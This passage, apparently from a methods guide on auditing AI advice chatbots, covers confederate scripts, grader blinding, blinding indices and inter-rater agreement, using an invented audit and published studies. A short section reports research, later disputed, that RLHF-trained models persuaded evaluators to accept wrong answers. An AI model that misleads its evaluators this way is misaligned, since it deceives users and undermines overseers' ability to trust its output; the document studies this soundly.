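It gives more detail on adherence to the script. The scripts marked some facts to be disclosed only if asked. In a shoulder injury case, for instance, the patient first complains vaguely of upper back pain and admits only when pressed that lifting the arm makes it worse. The researchers rehearsed the cases to remove unintended cues and then reviewed recordings to confirm that the actors had followed the procedures. They also compared the actors' behaviour with the instruction guide as part of a qualitative analysis.

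However, the paper does not report how often the actors strayed from the script, or whether they strayed more with one agent than another. As an indirect check, a second actor repeated all four consultations for half of the 20 scenarios. The two actors' scores on the case-specific criteria ranked the physicians, the researchers' main system and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime very similarly (a Kendall's tau-b of 0.915, where 1 means identical rankings). Their ratings of how well the "doctor" had addressed the patient's concerns showed no agreement (−0.063). Because the actors both played the patients and graded the consultations, the disagreement could have come from the acting, the grading or changes in what the AI said.

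The researchers recommend using professional actors and auditing their performance, including checking that different actors play a case consistently. The actors would still notice some differences. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* used professional actors, and its physicians kept their cameras off so that their appearance wouldn't influence the ratings. But the study also compared a text version of an AI system with a video version, and the actors could tell these apart because they typed to one and talked to the other.

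Undercover confederates normally see the adviser's brand, so auditors have a better chance of hiding which adviser they suspect and what they expect it to get wrong than of hiding the brand.

### Keeping the invented audit on script

Suppose the four confederates in the invented audit each put five questions a week to both advisers, and so collect its 200 transcripts in five weeks.

Before they start, the auditors turn each script into rules that another person can check. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, an undercover study of online doctors in China, used scripts with a background story, an opening statement, answers to likely questions and closing words. The scripts also gave the actors set language for insisting on a diagnosis, a prescription or lifestyle advice if the doctor didn't offer it. This is a good way to control pressure, because the confederate can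 still push for an answer but pushes every adviser equally. The rules for the cancelled flight might look like this:

| Rule | What the confederate does |
|---|---|
| Say at the start | The airline cancelled tomorrow's flight and offered a voucher. The ticket was non-refundable. |
| Say only if asked | "I haven't accepted the voucher yet." |
| Never say | What the rules might be, what they think the answer is, or what another adviser told them |
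| Push once, if there is no clear recommendation | "Which of those should I do?" |
| Stop | When the adviser has made a recommendation, or after eight messages |

Checking whether confederates follow these rules is easier with AI advice than with human advisers, because the auditors already have full transcripts. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, actors visited clinics with audio recorders hidden in a purse or pocket and met a project coordinator after each visit. A regular debrief could still help AI auditors find technical problems, but the coordinator shouldn't comment on the advice, since a reaction to one of Alder's answers could reveal the suspicion to the confederate.

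Each week, a coder who has no other role in the audit reads four randomly chosen transcripts from each confederate, two with Alder and two with Birch. The coder doesn't know the hypothesis, the confederate's name or the graders' scores, and the advisers' names are removed from the transcripts. The coder first reads only the confederate's messages, checking for missing facts, forbidden statements and extra pressure, and then reads the adviser's messages to see whether the adviser asked for the facts that the confederate revealed. Mixing in a few transcripts from earlier weeks helps hide each transcript's date and shows whether the coder has become stricter.

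If each transcript involves ten checks, every confederate gets a weekly fidelity score out of 40. The auditors set the minimum at 36, or 90%. *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study*, which examined the treatment of cancer pain, set the same minimum percentage for its actors after giving them 50 hours of training. Its scale covered tone and emotion as well as facts. The invented scores are:

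| Confederate | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 38 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| Ben | 35 | 38 | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Carla | 38 | 37 | 37 | 31 | 38 |
| Dev | 37 | 38 | 38 | 37 | 38 |

Ben fell below the minimum of 36 in week 1 and Carla in week 4. A confederate who passes 93% of checks in the long run will still score below 36 in about one week in seven, so the coder reads the other six transcripts from each low-scoring week. Ben passes 93 of the 100 checks, so his low score was probably bad luck, but Carla passes only 79.

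Carla passed 47 of 50 checks with Birch but only 32 of 50 with Alder, mostly because she kept adding "are you sure?" to the script. She had noticed that Alder often changes its answer when challenged. If the auditors had looked only at her combined score, they would have known that she was drifting from the script but not that this could bias the comparison between the advisers.

All four confederates then take the same recorded refresher on the script, including the rule to push only once. If the auditors told Carla that she had been too hard on Alder, she might work out which adviser they suspected or become too easy on it, as some of Rosenthal's experimenters may have done. Her score recovers in week 5.

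At the end, the coder reads the remaining transcripts and lists the serious deviations, using a definition that the auditors wrote before the audit began. A larger audit might have to estimate the rate of deviations from a sample, but 200 transcripts are few enough to check in full. Suppose that 12 of the 100 questions had a serious deviation in at least one of their two conversations. The auditors analyse the results with and without those questions, dropping both advisers' answers each time so that the comparison still covers the same questions:

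| | Alder's confident errors | Birch's confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 16 (16.0%) | 10 (10.0%) |
| Without the 12 questions | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 9 of 88 (10.2%) |

The gap falls from six points to about one, so the auditors can't confidently attribute the original gap to the advisers. But the smaller gap may also be wrong, because Carla may sometimes have asked "are you sure?" after Alder had already said something alarming, and dropping that conversation would remove a genuine error. To check, the graders can mark the message in which each error first appears. If four of Alder's six excluded errors appeared only after an extra push, the two that appeared before it are evidence against Alder.

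If there is time, a better solution is for a different confederate to ask both advisers all 12 questions again in the same week. The questions to repeat should come from the coder's list, because someone who has seen the scores might choose the ones with surprising results.

After the last session, before revealing anything, the auditors ask each confederate what they think the audit was for, which adviser was under suspicion and why. With only four confederates, the number of correct guesses can't show much, because all four would pick Alder one time in 16 even if they chose between Alder and Birch at random. Their reasons could be more useful. If Carla says she had worked out by week 3 that the audit was about whether Alder gives in to pressure, the auditors should look again at everything she typed to Alder after that.

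## Whether graders can be kept blind, and whether it changes their scores

Graders start work after the conversations have ended, so auditors can hide things from them without changing the advice. That makes graders easier to blind than confederates, but many researchers don't blind them or don't report whether they did. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people scored the output of language models. Only 41 (29%) explicitly reported blinded evaluation. Another 20 (14%) used unblinded evaluation, and 80 (56%) gave no information.

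Some of the studies that don't mention blinding may have blinded their graders anyway, and others may have had little to blind them to. Tam and colleagues define blinding as not knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote the answer, which doesn't apply to a study that scores a single chatbot. Only 29 of the 142 studies compared language models with each other, so the review provides little evidence of how often researchers hide which chatbot wrote an answer when graders score more than one. It also can't show whether practice has improved since 2024.

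### Hiding the source, and what it costs

The simplest method is to show every answer in the same typeface and layout. Feng, Patel and colleagues did this in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which compared OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They recruited 149 American physicians and matched them to real clinical questions in their own specialties. For each question, a physician saw answers from two of the four systems, side by side and in random order, and chose the better one on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness.

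Citations could reveal which system wrote an answer, because each system has its own way of citing and tends to draw on different sources. The researchers therefore randomly assigned about two-thirds of the physicians to see only the text and the rest to see the text with citations. They used the text-only ratings for their main analysis.

Removing the citations made it harder to judge two of the five qualities. Physicians in the text-only group still had to decide which answer had more authoritative sources and which was easier to verify, but they could go only by any sources mentioned in the text. OpenEvidence's largest lead in this group was on source quality, where the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 38.8 percentage points, compared with 24.7 points on accuracy. It's hard to know what the physicians were rating when they scored source quality without the citations.

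The results were broadly similar among physicians who saw the citations, although the order of the other three systems changed somewhat. Citations might have revealed which system wrote an answer, or they might have helped physicians judge it, and the design can't separate these explanations. An audit could separate them by converting all citations to one format, which would hide each system's citation style but not its choice of sources.

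A shared layout also leaves the length of an answer visible. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, so a physician could have learned to recognise it without knowing its name. Every system did better than its rivals on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may have contained more useful information, or physicians may have taken length as a sign of quality. The median physician submitted their ratings after 127 seconds, which leaves little time to check facts in two answers.

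Knowing who runs a study can also help graders guess which systems they are rating. OpenEvidence sent the invitations and conducted the survey, following a plan agreed with the researchers, who don't work for the company. Nobody told the physicians which systems they were comparing, but anyone who noticed who had invited them could have guessed that OpenEvidence was one of the four. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and some may have recognised its style. OpenEvidence also led among those without accounts, but by a smaller margin. None of the five rating questions was about the source, so the study can't show whether recognition explains the difference in margin.

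#### Rewriting the answers

Rewriting removes more clues than a shared layout does, but it can also alter the advice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a Boston clinic. Patients described their symptoms to Google's AMIE system up to five days before seeing a primary care provider. Eight internists later compared AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans with the providers'. Three internists rated each of 98 cases.

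In each case, the researchers first cut the longer list of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model AMIE ran on for the first half of the study, rewrite both treatment plans to sound as if a chatbot had written them. Every plan had to contain exactly two diagnostic steps, two treatment steps and two follow-up steps, each 10 to 20 words long. Some of the eight internists had also supervised patients' conversations with AMIE, so the researchers never gave them cases they had supervised.

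The instructions for rewriting the plans were difficult to follow exactly because the model had to produce two steps under each heading without adding or removing anything. It could fit a plan with five tests only by combining some of them, and if a plan had no treatment, it had nothing to put under "treatment." Making the lists of diagnoses equally long could also remove correct answers. AMIE included the final diagnosis in its first seven suggestions in 88 cases but in its first three in only 73, so cutting all of its lists to three would have removed the final diagnosis in 15 cases.

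The researchers checked whether rewriting had changed the medical meaning. In 30 cases from each source, raters flagged one addition and two other changes in AMIE's output, and none in the providers'. This could mean that rewriting altered about a tenth of AMIE's output, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%, and the difference between the sources could also be due to chance. The check was still worth doing, because a change that affects only one source can bias a comparison even if the graders are perfectly blind.

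Rewriting is particularly risky in an audit that counts confident errors. Suppose Birch writes, "£25,000 may be this year's ISA limit, but I am not certain. Confirm it before you move any money." Someone asked to turn this into a short recommendation might write, "Put up to £25,000 into your ISA this tax year." Birch's figure is wrong but comes with a suitable warning. The rewrite drops that warning, so graders would blame Birch for a confident error when the rewriter had added the confidence.

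One solution is to give the two judgements to different graders. One group could judge factual accuracy from rewritten answers, while another judges the warnings from the original wording, with only the names and logos removed. The second group could more easily guess which adviser wrote an answer, but they would be judging what the adviser actually wrote.

#### Telling graders a cover story

Graders can't look for signs of AI if they don't know any of the answers came from AI. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven chatbots and five early-career heart specialists on 12 emergencies that might arise during a heart procedure. They told 30 experienced cardiologists that the study was comparing the knowledge of 12 "fellows", or trainee specialists. The cardiologists scored all 12 sets of answers, displayed side by side in random order, without being told that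 seven of the fellows were chatbots.

To support this story, another cardiologist edited the chatbots' answers to match the physicians' style. The editor removed disclaimers and conversational filler but was not supposed to change the clinical content. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that the editing might have affected tone or emphasis. ChatGPT scored only 6.69 points higher than the physicians on a 120-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 0.00, so a slight change in tone might have been enough to make the difference statistically insignificant.

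Removing disclaimers would be a worse problem in an audit of advice to the public, because a disclaimer may be the warning that graders are looking for. The editor also has to know which answers came from chatbots, and so could favour some of them. Brodeur and colleagues avoided part of this problem by rewriting both sources with the same process.

The cover story deceived the graders about something that might have affected their decision to take part. It may also have changed how strictly they marked, because an experienced doctor might forgive a trainee's mistake but not a commercial product's. If so, the comparison could still be fair even though all the scores were too generous. Ayres and Siegelman, by contrast, gave their car-buying testers a true but incomplete explanation. Auditors could similarly tell graders they are scoring answers from "different advice services," without saying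 how many there are or which one is under suspicion.

### Did the graders know anyway?

Graders may still recognise the source of an answer after names are removed. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from ChatGPT and from physicians to 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to a German advice service. The researchers removed any statement that revealed the source and labelled the answers A and B in random order. The three doctors who scored them still identified ChatGPT's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 pairs.

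Length was an obvious clue to which answers came from ChatGPT. Its answers had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. The three doctors who graded the answers also helped write the paper, and they may have known that an earlier study had found the same difference in length. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the graders were in effect unblinded and that this could have caused confirmation bias.

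The doctors preferred the physicians' answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the pairs. They found factual errors in 23 to 39 of ChatGPT's answers, depending on the doctor, and in only 4 to 12 of the physicians'. Because they nearly always recognised the source, we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap came from the answers and how much from the doctors' opinion of ChatGPT. Some of the errors are still beyond dispute, such as ChatGPT's description of Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-3.5 in 2023, so current systems may not make the same mistakes or have such a recognisable style.

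In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite with CaBot, an AI system that writes about difficult medical cases in the style of an expert. Five internists compared its discussions with physicians' discussions published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They read 31 pairs and identified the source of only 16 of the 62 texts (26%).

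The researchers had designed CaBot to be hard to recognise. For each case, they gave it two published discussions to imitate and told it to avoid bullet points and concluding sections. They had also refined it on other cases with feedback from physicians. One of the internists thought that CaBot's text had "human speech patterns" and that the physician's had "AI speech patterns." This approach avoids editing the answers afterwards, but auditors can't use it on a public chatbot without changing the advice they are trying to test.

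#### Bang's blinding index

The percentage of correct guesses can be misleading, particularly if graders are allowed to say that they don't know. Heejung Bang, Liyun Ni and Clarence Davis proposed a better measure for drug trials in *Assessment of Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2004). For each source, the index is

(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know".

An index of 1 means everyone identified the source correctly, and −1 means everyone got it wrong. The index is 0 if everyone answers "don't know" or if correct and wrong guesses are equally common, as they would be on average if people guessed at random.

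Calculating the index separately for each source prevents opposite mistakes from cancelling out. Suppose a grader in the invented audit says Alder wrote all 200 answers. The grader will be right about Alder's 100 and wrong about Birch's 100. The overall success rate is 50%, which looks like random guessing, but the index is 1 for Alder and −1 for Birch. When graders know that each pair contains one answer from each source, as in Krichevsky's study, a guess about one answer determines the guess about the other, so the two indices are the same.

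The approximate results for the three studies are:

| Study | Correct | Wrong | No guess | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues, least experienced doctor | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 58 | 24 | 16 | 0.35 |
| Buckley and colleagues | 16 | 45 | 1 | −0.47 |

Brodeur and colleagues present their result as a success because the internists guessed the source correctly in only 59% of cases. But the internists made no guess in another 16% of cases, so about 70% of the guesses they did make were right (58 of 82). Random guessing would have got about 41 right on average, and would have been very unlikely to get 58. Rewriting probably hid the source from some internists but not all.

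The internists may have guessed who wrote each plan more from its content than its style. The primary care providers could examine patients and read their medical records, while AMIE could do neither. A plan that reflected examination results would have pointed to a provider however carefully the researchers rewrote it. The internists also rated the providers' plans as more practical and cost-effective, and someone who expects AI systems to order too many tests could have guessed correctly from that difference.

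CaBot's index of −0.47 means that the internists did worse than chance. They were wrong about 45 of the texts, or roughly three-quarters, whereas random guessers would be wrong about half. They must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of text and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Perhaps they expected AI to write stiffly and found that the physicians' discussions were stiffer.

The result is less certain than it would be with 62 independent guesses. An internist who mistook CaBot's text for the physician's would also have mistaken the physician's for CaBot's, so there were at most 31 independent decisions. Random guessing would get eight or fewer of 31 pairs right about once in 190 attempts, compared with about once in 11,000 for 16 or fewer of 62 independent guesses. Five people made all the guesses, so one or two with a firm but mistaken idea of how AI writes could have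 had a large effect.

In Buckley and colleagues' study, the internists often distinguished CaBot's discussions from the physicians' but mislabelled them. This describes the result more accurately than the paper's conclusion that they couldn't distinguish the two. A false belief about who wrote a text can affect its score as much as a true one. An internist who distrusts AI would mark down the text that they wrongly attribute to it, which in this study would usually have been the physician's. The internists scored CaBot higher than the physicians on all four measures of quality, and their mislabelling could have contributed to that.

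#### When to ask graders to guess

Graders, like confederates, may guess correctly because of the quality of the answers, even when blinding hasn't failed. Drug trials have the same problem, because patients who get better tend to guess that they received the real drug. Partly for this reason, in 2010 the CONSORT guideline stopped asking researchers to report whether blinding had worked.

Even so, asking graders for guesses is worthwhile, as the Alberta tool suggests, provided the auditors also ask for reasons. If a grader says "It always ends with a numbered list", the auditors should have changed the layout, while "it gave the wrong tax limit again" may only reflect the quality of the answer. Graders should guess after they have finished scoring, because asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues.

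All three studies asked people to tell an AI system from a doctor. Telling one chatbot from another may be harder, because chatbots tend to share features such as long, orderly answers. A grader who uses one of them every day might still recognise it, but none of the studies tested that.

### Does knowing the source change the scores?

Unblinding matters only if graders score an answer differently when they know or believe it came from a particular source. Medical researchers have studied a similar question by comparing blinded and unblinded assessors of patients' health, but their reviews have reached different conclusions.

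In *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (2012), Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues examined 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. On average, the unblinded assessors made treatments look better, exaggerating the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in the treated and untreated groups, by 36%. For example, if blinded assessors obtained an odds ratio of 0.80 for a bad outcome, unblinded assessors would typically have obtained about 0.51. The size and direction of the difference varied widely between trials.

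Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a similar bias when assessors rated outcomes on a scale, such as symptom severity. Their *Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials with Measurement Scale Outcomes* (2013) estimated that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment by 68%, with a plausible range of 14% to 230%.

*Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials* (2020), by Helene Moustgaard and colleagues, used a much larger sample of 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. For outcomes that required some judgement from assessors, trials with unblinded assessors had almost the same average results as trials with blinded ones. The ratio of their odds ratios was 1.01, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.18. The researchers suggested that blinding might matter less than people believe, but that their method might also have missed its effect.

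The earlier reviews are more relevant to whether a particular grader would score the same answer differently if unblinded. They compared assessments of the same patients in the same trial, so differences between treatments, hospitals or patients couldn't explain the result. Moustgaard's team compared different trials, which could have differed in many other ways. But the trials in the earlier reviews were few and unusual. Researchers may pay for two sets of assessors because they expect bias, so 36% is probably a poor guide to the average trial.

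The two findings are also compatible if unblinded assessors are biased in different directions. Some may hope that a treatment works, while others are sceptical or, like some of Rosenthal's experimenters, try too hard to be fair. The average bias across many trials could then be close to zero even if some trials were badly biased. That wouldn't help an auditor, because opposite biases in other people's audits don't correct the scores in their own.

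In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the internists identified the source more often than chance would explain, but they preferred the provider's treatment plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated the plans as equal in the other 47. These results are consistent with either little bias or biases that cancelled out. Comparing the ratings from correct and incorrect guesses would help show which.

#### Changing only the label

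Experiments that put different labels on the same advice are a more direct test. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice* (2024), Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed people medical advice that supposedly came from a physician, an AI system or a physician using AI. The 2,280 participants in their two studies rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a study by Weis and colleagues that also found a bias against medical advice labelled as AI-generated.

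Most of an audit's graders will be experts, who might be better at ignoring a label. Susanne Gaube and colleagues tested this in *Do as AI Say* (2021) by giving physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, while physicians with less experience of reading X-rays did not. So the radiologists' expertise didn't stop the label from affecting their ratings, and it may have made them more sceptical of AI.

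Both groups of physicians made worse diagnoses when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. This suggests that a source label can change how people rate advice without helping them notice its mistakes. It is another reason to give graders in an audit a documented correct answer.

Labels can also raise ratings. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline asked people to judge advertising and campaign material. People rated material higher when they knew a human expert had written it, but knowing that AI was involved didn't lower their ratings. Although advertising is very different from medical or financial advice, the result shows why auditors need a condition with no label. Without one, they couldn't tell whether the "human" label had raised scores or the "AI" label had lowered them.

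These experiments show that labels can affect general ratings of quality and reliability. They don't show how often an expert would mistake a sound answer for a confident error, or how ratings would change if the labels named two rival chatbots. Brand names could matter too, since Morabito and colleagues found that a flattering description raised people's opinion of a model's intelligence.

It would also be a mistake to infer that blinding is unnecessary because blinded and unblinded graders give the same median score. Suppose each group rates the safety of the same 100 answers on a five-point scale:

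| Safety score | Blinded graders | Unblinded graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dangerous) | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 (safe) | 30 | 30 |

The median is 4 in both groups, but the unblinded graders call more than three times as many answers dangerous. An audit of confident errors depends on the answers at the bottom of the scale, which the median does not show. The comparison is fair only if both groups score the same answers and the auditors assign graders to the groups at random. Otherwise, harder questions or stricter graders in one group could create a difference or hide one.

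### An invented case of unequal strictness

Suppose Alder and Birch each make confident errors in 10% of their answers. The graders trust Birch and distrust Alder. They catch 90% of Birch's errors and wrongly flag 2% of its sound answers. They read Alder's answers more suspiciously, so they catch 95% of its errors but wrongly flag 6% of its sound answers. For every 1,000 answers from each adviser, the results will on average be:

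| | Birch (trusted) | Alder (distrusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors made | 100 | 100 |
| Confident errors caught | 90 | 95 |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged | 18 | 54 |
| Confident errors recorded | 108 (10.8%) | 149 (14.9%) |

The audit will report a gap of 4.1 percentage points between two equally good advisers. Only 0.5 points arise because the graders catch a larger share of Alder's errors. The other 3.6 come from the grading of sound answers, which contributes more because sound answers outnumber errors nine to one. A grader could catch nearly all of both advisers' errors and still cause the gap.

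After the first round, the auditors could therefore have a new source-blind grader reread only the 257 flagged answers instead of all 2,000. If this grader identified every mistaken flag, Birch would have 90 recorded errors and Alder 95, so the gap would fall to half a point. The auditors should mix in some unflagged answers, because a grader who knows that every answer was flagged may be too ready to agree. The unflagged answers would also give a rough estimate of how many errors the first graders missed.

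If the original graders had no way of knowing which adviser gave each piece of advice, they would have to apply the same standard to both. The false gap would then disappear, although both recorded rates could still be too high.

Imperfect blinding gives a result somewhere in between, and Bang's index can help to estimate it. Suppose the graders use the strict standard for any answer that they attribute to Alder, the lenient one for any that they attribute to Birch, and a standard halfway between the two when they have no guess. If the index is the same for both advisers, the false gap will on average be the index multiplied by 4.1 points. The indices from the three studies would give very different results:

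- At 0.97, as in Krichevsky's study, Alder would look worse by 4.0 points, so the blinding would have achieved almost nothing.
- At 0.35, as in Brodeur's, Alder would look worse by 1.4 points.
- At −0.47, as in Buckley's, Birch would look worse by 1.9 points, because the graders would usually be punishing it for being Alder.

This estimate is rough because it assumes that graders are equally likely to recognise good and bad answers. It fails if they attribute an answer to Alder because they have noticed a mistake in it. The size of the bias is also invented, and the index can't measure it. Graders who recognise every answer but have no opinion of either adviser would have an index of 1 and produce no false gap.

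Auditors could measure the bias in their own audit by adapting the label experiments. After locking the blind scores, they could give the same transcripts to new graders with the name "Alder" or "Birch" attached at random, so that half of the labels are false. If the new graders record more errors in answers labelled "Alder," whichever adviser wrote them, the name is affecting the scores. Graders who recognised the adviser's style would see through a false label, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The auditors would have to tell the graders about the deception afterwards and keep these scores out of the main results.

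## Whether graders agree about confident errors

Hiding the advisers' names can stop graders from holding Alder to a stricter standard than Birch, but it doesn't ensure that two graders will judge an answer the same way. If one grader finds eight confident errors and another finds a different eight, the total is weak evidence about the advisers, even if neither grader knew the names.

### Why certainty hides mistakes

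To label an answer a confident error, a grader has to judge both whether it is false and whether its tone is confident. These judgements can interfere with each other, because people tend to believe a firm statement.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers labelled a subset of the answers themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers underestimated how many answers contained factual errors, and they did so by more when the answers were assertive.

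The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.) Graders like these crowdworkers would miss some confident errors and wrongly flag some hesitant but correct advice.

A bad impression of an answer also affected how people judged its facts. Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that belonged to a different question, and told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the question. The facts in these answers were no less accurate, but the crowdworkers still marked the answers as less factual. A grader might similarly mark down a rambling answer for accuracy.

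The comparison with expert labels is less reliable, because the researchers who produced those labels knew what they expected to find. They acknowledge that the labels aren't strictly unbiased. The test also used models from 2023 and graders who weren't specialists. Nobody appears to have repeated it with expert graders and current chatbots.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training can make wrong answers more persuasive. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave 35 evaluators a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted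 rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after RLHF, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a different training method.

That result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind it and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims, though they don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Their criticism is about how Wen's team trained the models, so it probably doesn't affect the simpler finding that, even before RLHF, evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted more than two in five wrong answers.

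*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research suggesting that chatbots often don't sound unsure when they are likely to be wrong, which would make their tone a less useful clue to errors. One study found that models favored decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Another, from 2023, found that their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

Advice that is technically true but misleading is even harder to grade consistently. In the persuasion experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, judges agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category (a kappa of 0.36 and an alpha of 0.44, two measures explained below). However, only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement without an outright false one. If such conversations are as rare in ordinary advice, an audit that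 counted only false statements would miss few bad conversations. But they may be more common there, because the persuaders in these experiments were arguing for assigned positions.

### Five ways to measure agreement

Suppose that two graders independently read the 200 answers in the invented audit and flag those they consider confident errors:

| | Second grader flags it | Second grader doesn't |
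|---|---|---|
| **First grader flags it** | 8 | 8 |
| **First grader doesn't** | 8 | 176 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the graders gave the same verdict, which here is (8 + 176) / 200 = 92%.

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance. Each grader flagged 16 answers, or 8%. If both had flagged answers at random at that rate, they would have agreed on 0.08² + 0.92² = 85.3% of them. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

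(0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. It assumes that graders guess only when an answer is hard to judge, so its estimate is low when one verdict is rare. Here the estimate is 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7%, which gives an AC1 of (0.92 − 0.147) / (1 − 0.147) = 0.91.

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much the graders disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance. The graders disagreed on 8% of the answers, and would have disagreed on about 14.8% if someone had shuffled all their verdicts, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.148 = 0.46. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing scores, and it can count scores of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5.

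The intraclass correlation (ICC) is mainly for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or random inconsistency. Researchers often report one ICC for a single grader and a higher one for the average of several. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the single-grader ICC in this example is also 0.46.

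The most practical question for an auditor is how often one grader's flag is matched by the other's, which none of these figures measures directly. The two graders raised 32 flags in total, and 16 of those were on the eight answers that both flagged, so agreement on flagged answers is 50%.

### Which figures to report when errors are rare

Raw agreement can be the same even when the grading is very different. The table compares the audit above with two other invented sets of 200 answers, one in which the graders never flag the same answer and one in which errors are common.

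| | The audit | No shared flags | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders flag | 8 | 0 | 92 |
| Only one grader flags | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Neither flags | 176 | 184 | 92 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on flagged answers | 50% | 0% | 92% |

AC1 is 0.91 in the second column because the graders agreed that most of the answers were sound, but they didn't agree on a single error. An audit that reported only AC1 or raw agreement could make unreliable flags look excellent.

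Kappa can be low even for competent graders when errors are rare. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of confident errors and wrongly flag 2% of sound answers, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be about 0.78 if half of the answers were errors but only 0.27 if 1% were. Some statisticians consider this drop a defect, but it also reflects a real problem for an audit, because about two-thirds of each grader's flags would be false alarms at the 1% error rate.

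An audit of rare errors should therefore report the four counts in the first table, since readers can calculate the other measures from them. It should give the most prominence to agreement on flagged answers, with kappa or alpha beside it. It can also include AC1, but not as the only measure. The auditors should give a range for the agreement on flagged answers, because with so few flags the 50% could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Separate counts for Alder and Birch would show whether the graders found one adviser harder to judge.

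The audit's error rate also depends on the rule for combining the graders' verdicts. It is 4% if an answer counts as a confident error only when both graders flag it, and 12% if one flag is enough.

### Psychiatrists who applied different standards

Experts with similar training can still disagree a great deal about safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists didn't know which of four models had written each answer. After a 90-minute training session together, they scored every answer on eight five-point scales with written descriptions.

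The ICC for one psychiatrist, pooled across the scales, was 0.269, meaning that only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, which covered how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, the ICC was 0.087 and alpha was −0.203. The negative alpha means the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have if their ratings had been shuffled.

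Graders disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. For answers that might support suicidal thoughts, ratings were on average 0.598 points from the psychiatrists' mean, compared with 0.461 for answers that might punish behaviour linked to ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most disputed subjects, although their table puts answers that might reinforce hallucinations slightly higher, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 of a point, and comparing one of the highest of ten categories with the lowest can make a chance difference look more convincing than it is.

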